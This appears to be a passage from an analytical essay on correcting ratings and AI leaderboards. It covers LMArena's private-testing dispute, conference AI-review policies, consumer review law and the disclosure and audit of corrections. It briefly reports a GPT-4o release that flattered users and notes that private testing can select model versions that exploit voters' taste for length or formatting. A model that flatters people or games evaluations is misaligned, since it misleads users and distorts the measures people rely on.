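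Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says this advantage fades as new visitors vote, which is true of the part due to luck. If the 20 points came from 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would cut the excess to about 10 points, and 18,000 would cut it to about 2. By LMArena's analysis, 50 private tests add around 11 points after 3,000 votes.

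A company that privately tests 27 versions of a model can keep the one Arena's visitors like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena's staff regard this as a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. That is true if votes measure quality, but to the extent that voters reward mere length or formatting, private testing helps companies find the version that exploits those tastes.

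The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Arena's staff point out that they published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this. They say they launched private versions to measure the effect, after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than expected.

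Part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena's staff objected that open models received 40.9%. The staff's figure includes open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may keep the training data and code private. Singh and colleagues put the share of those models at 29.7%, so their total for open models is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

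Arena data matters because companies can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's staff rightly note that an AI model, not human voters, judges that benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would improve a model's Arena ranking.

Arena also shows the strongest models more often, to give visitors better answers. The reason is sensible, but the policy gives more data to companies that are already ahead. A rule that applies equally to everyone can therefore still favor some of the companies being ranked.

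Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. The staff promised only to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the company tests more than 10 models at once. A company could therefore test 10 without any mark. Arena had written the rule, judged the complaint about it and chosen the remedy.

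### Five ways of choosing

An operator that decides alone can act quickly. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed how it scores the way AI agents respond to users' corrections. The old score gave credit only when a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The new score counts every turn that Arena can assess. Twelve days later, Arena replaced its measure of errors in command-line work, which changed many models' rankings. Both new measures seem better, and outsiders would probably have taken longer to notice the flaws. Arena explained each change publicly and promised to release recalculated scores.

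But nobody outside Arena had to approve either change. Arena is also a business, and it wrote that it wanted the community "and our customers" to understand the changes. An operator can also misjudge its own evidence, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

Professional bodies know their field and can run careful experiments. According to Baumann and colleagues, the AI conference NeurIPS is testing AI assistance in 2026 by randomly assigning reviewers to work with no AI, open-ended AI help or structured AI help. Senior reviewers assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. Few companies have published such a well-controlled test of their own corrections.

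Agreement within a profession is harder to achieve. In 2025 NeurIPS banned reviewers from writing with AI, but in 2026 ICLR allowed it. Another conference, ICML, offered both policies in 2026, then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, after detecting reviewers who had used AI despite agreeing not to. Members' wishes don't always decide the policy. In one survey, 56% of reviewers for ICLR 2025 did not support official AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues add that conferences rarely disclose how they use AI behind the scenes. A profession may also neglect outsiders, since reviewers want less work and authors want fast decisions, while the public mostly wants reliable science.

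A public body doesn't depend on sales or advertising, and citizens can hold its political leaders responsible. On Compar:IA, which the French state runs, style control pushed a model from the French company Mistral far down the ranking, even though a government might be tempted to favor its own country's companies. Public control would be less reassuring if the state had to summarize complaints about its own hospitals. A government can also impose one formula on a whole market, and an error in that formula would then affect the whole market rather than one of several competing sites.

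Raters can choose a correction collectively without holding a vote. Reviewers at a conference score papers on criteria such as originality and writing, then give an overall recommendation. They disagree about how much each criterion should count, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia proposed learning one rule from all the reviewers and applying it to every paper. The rule is the one that best predicts the reviewers' overall recommendations from their criterion scores.

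They also proved that only one measure of fit, within a broad family, meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that no reviewer can pull the rule closer to her own view by exaggerating. That measure sums the absolute differences between the predicted and actual recommendations. Suppose three reviewers give identical criterion scores but overall marks of 6, 6 and 9. The mark with the smallest total difference is 6, and it stays at 6 if the third reviewer raises her mark to 10. An average would rise from 7 to 7.33.

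This method gives reviewers good reason to accept the rule as their own, but it can't correct a bias they share. If nearly all of them give too much weight to polished writing, the learned rule will do the same. The method also gives no say to readers or to the people whose papers are under review.

The fifth way is to let each reader choose. Visitors to Arena can filter the votes behind some rankings, and since October 2026 they have been able to see an image ranking based only on comparisons from agent sessions. A similar switch for style control lets readers who value headings and bold text keep the effect of that formatting in the ranking, so no one has to decide for everybody whether formatting is a bias.

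A setting that lets readers choose the correction leaves a lot of power with whoever picks the default, because many people never change it. Readers can also keep switching until they find the ranking they hoped for. Nor does a setting help those being rated, since a restaurant loses customers if most readers use a setting that treats it unfairly. A setting also works poorly for reward models, because developers train a chatbot before most of its users see it. A user can ask for blunter answers but can't undo the training.

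### What the law covers

None of the main rules on consumer reviews in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically mentions reweighting genuine reviews. Only the UK's official guidance mentions AI summaries.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has a *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* that bans fake reviews and payment for reviews that express a particular opinion. Its *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected violators, reproduces the rule as it stood in December 2025 and mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a consumer submits and a site publishes, including a star rating without text, but it does not mention summaries or averages.

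The rule does forbid a business to present the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received if it has suppressed some for being negative. But a review counts as suppressed only if the site doesn't make it available for display. A summary that ignored both 1-star reviews of a blender, or a formula that gave them less weight, would therefore not seem to break this clause as long as shoppers could still find the reviews further down the page.

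Another clause of the review rule may cover some AI verdicts. It bars a business from falsely presenting a website or organization that it controls as a source of independent opinions, other than consumer reviews, on products that include its own. A shop that advertised its AI's rating of its own-brand kettle as independent might violate this clause. The FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices also still applies. The FTC used that ban in 2017, years before the review rule existed, against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites.

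The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, requires traders that show reviews to tell consumers whether and how they make sure that the reviewers used or bought the product. It also bans misrepresenting reviews to promote products. A misleading AI summary or a deceptively weighted average could violate the directive's general rules, but it mentions neither by name.

Many companies have ignored even the basic duty to inform. WiredGov's *Protecting consumers from misleading reviews* reports that European authorities checked websites for misleading reviews and concluded that at least 55% might be breaking the law. On 118 of the sites, they found no explanation of how the company prevented fake reviews. The European consumer organization BEUC argued in *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025) that EU law only partly addresses misleading reviews and is enforced inconsistently.

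On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the regulation would keep the substance of the old rules and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some violations. It would also forbid traders to design online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, a ban that might cover misleading summaries. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the directive still applies.

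The UK has gone furthest. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers "consumer review information", which means anything derived from or influenced by reviews. *Fake reviews* (2025), the official guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the act, lists overall ratings, summaries and rankings as examples. Companies must not publish such information in a misleading way. When they find fake reviews, they must delete them and correct the affected ratings and AI-generated summaries.

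The CMA's guidance requires some corrections and restricts others. A company must keep fake reviews from affecting its averages, and it may have to treat old reviews differently if the product has changed substantially. But it must not highlight positive reviews that don't reflect customers' overall experience. The CMA warns that removing a genuine negative review can mislead people as much as publishing a fake positive one. It doesn't explain how the law applies to a company that keeps every genuine review but adjusts the average to correct for conformity or harsh reviewers. That probably depends on whether the adjusted average's label misleads people.

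Five investigations that the CMA opened in March 2026 may clarify this. *Just Eat* (2026) concerns whether the food delivery company's ratings system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' stars, so it covers how ratings are calculated and not just fake reviews. The CMA had made no finding against Just Eat when it opened the case. The *Feefo consumer protection enforcement case* (2026) concerns 1-star reviews that allegedly did not appear on the car sales site Autotrader or count towards its ratings. If the CMA finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes.

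All these rules protect consumers deciding what to buy. They were not written for preference labels, and a developer who reweights labels before training a reward model publishes no rating that could mislead a shopper.

### Making a correction acceptable

An operator that wants people to accept its correction can disclose it, publish the uncorrected result, let people appeal and allow outsiders to check the work.

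Few ordinary readers are likely to use a disclosure they have to look for. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. People may care more about ratings than about licenses, but a page on statistical weights is hardly more appealing than a license agreement. Under the FTC's rule, an online disclosure isn't clear and conspicuous if people have to click on a link or hover over an icon to see it. The words "adjusted for old reviews" beside the stars would be more useful than a long explanation elsewhere.

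Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A shop shouldn't assume that disclosing its commercial interests makes a self-serving formula harmless.

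Disclosure can still work through the few people who study the details. Singh and colleagues relied partly on public records of Arena's votes, and Zilinskas and colleagues used the French government's published data to show how strongly style control affected the ranking. Most visitors to either site will never read these studies, but operators know that journalists and competitors will. For this purpose, data that others can reanalyze is more useful than a description of the method.

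Publishing the corrected and uncorrected results together, as Zilinskas and colleagues advise, also shows each company how much the correction lowered its standing. The operator should explain why it made one of them the default. Arena and Compar:IA could check their traffic to see how many visitors look at the non-default ranking. If hardly anyone does, publishing both mainly helps experts, and the choice of default needs as much scrutiny as a compulsory correction would.

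Those who receive ratings need a way to appeal, and they can't contest decisions they haven't been told about. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

Appeals can introduce bias too. Suppose a correction leaves half of a site's restaurants rated 0.2 stars too low and the other half 0.2 too high. If the underrated restaurants all appeal and win, while the overrated ones say nothing and keep their extra 0.2 stars, the site's average error rises from 0 to +0.1. When an appeal reveals a fault in the formula, the operator should therefore recalculate every rating, not only the complainant's. Reviewers also need protection, and the CMA tells sites not to remove genuine reviews just because a business objects to them.

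Outside auditors can check what readers and complainants can't see, such as whether an operator tried several formulas and kept the most profitable, but they need good records to do so. *Fake consumer reviews*, guidance from the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, describes a case in which an advertiser couldn't provide data on how it had calculated a product's star rating. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish which AI model versions they use in reviewing, how they use them and what instructions they give them, so that independent researchers can look for biases.

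If an operator publishes every detail of a correction, people can use those details to manipulate the result. For example, a seller who knows exactly which patterns make a review look fake can avoid them. An operator could publish the purpose and overall effect of a fake-review filter and give the details only to an auditor. The operator should not be able to choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, or to stop the auditor from publishing an unfavorable conclusion. A correction for old reviews or formatting needs much less secrecy, and outsiders need to know the rule to judge whether the operator's choice is fair.
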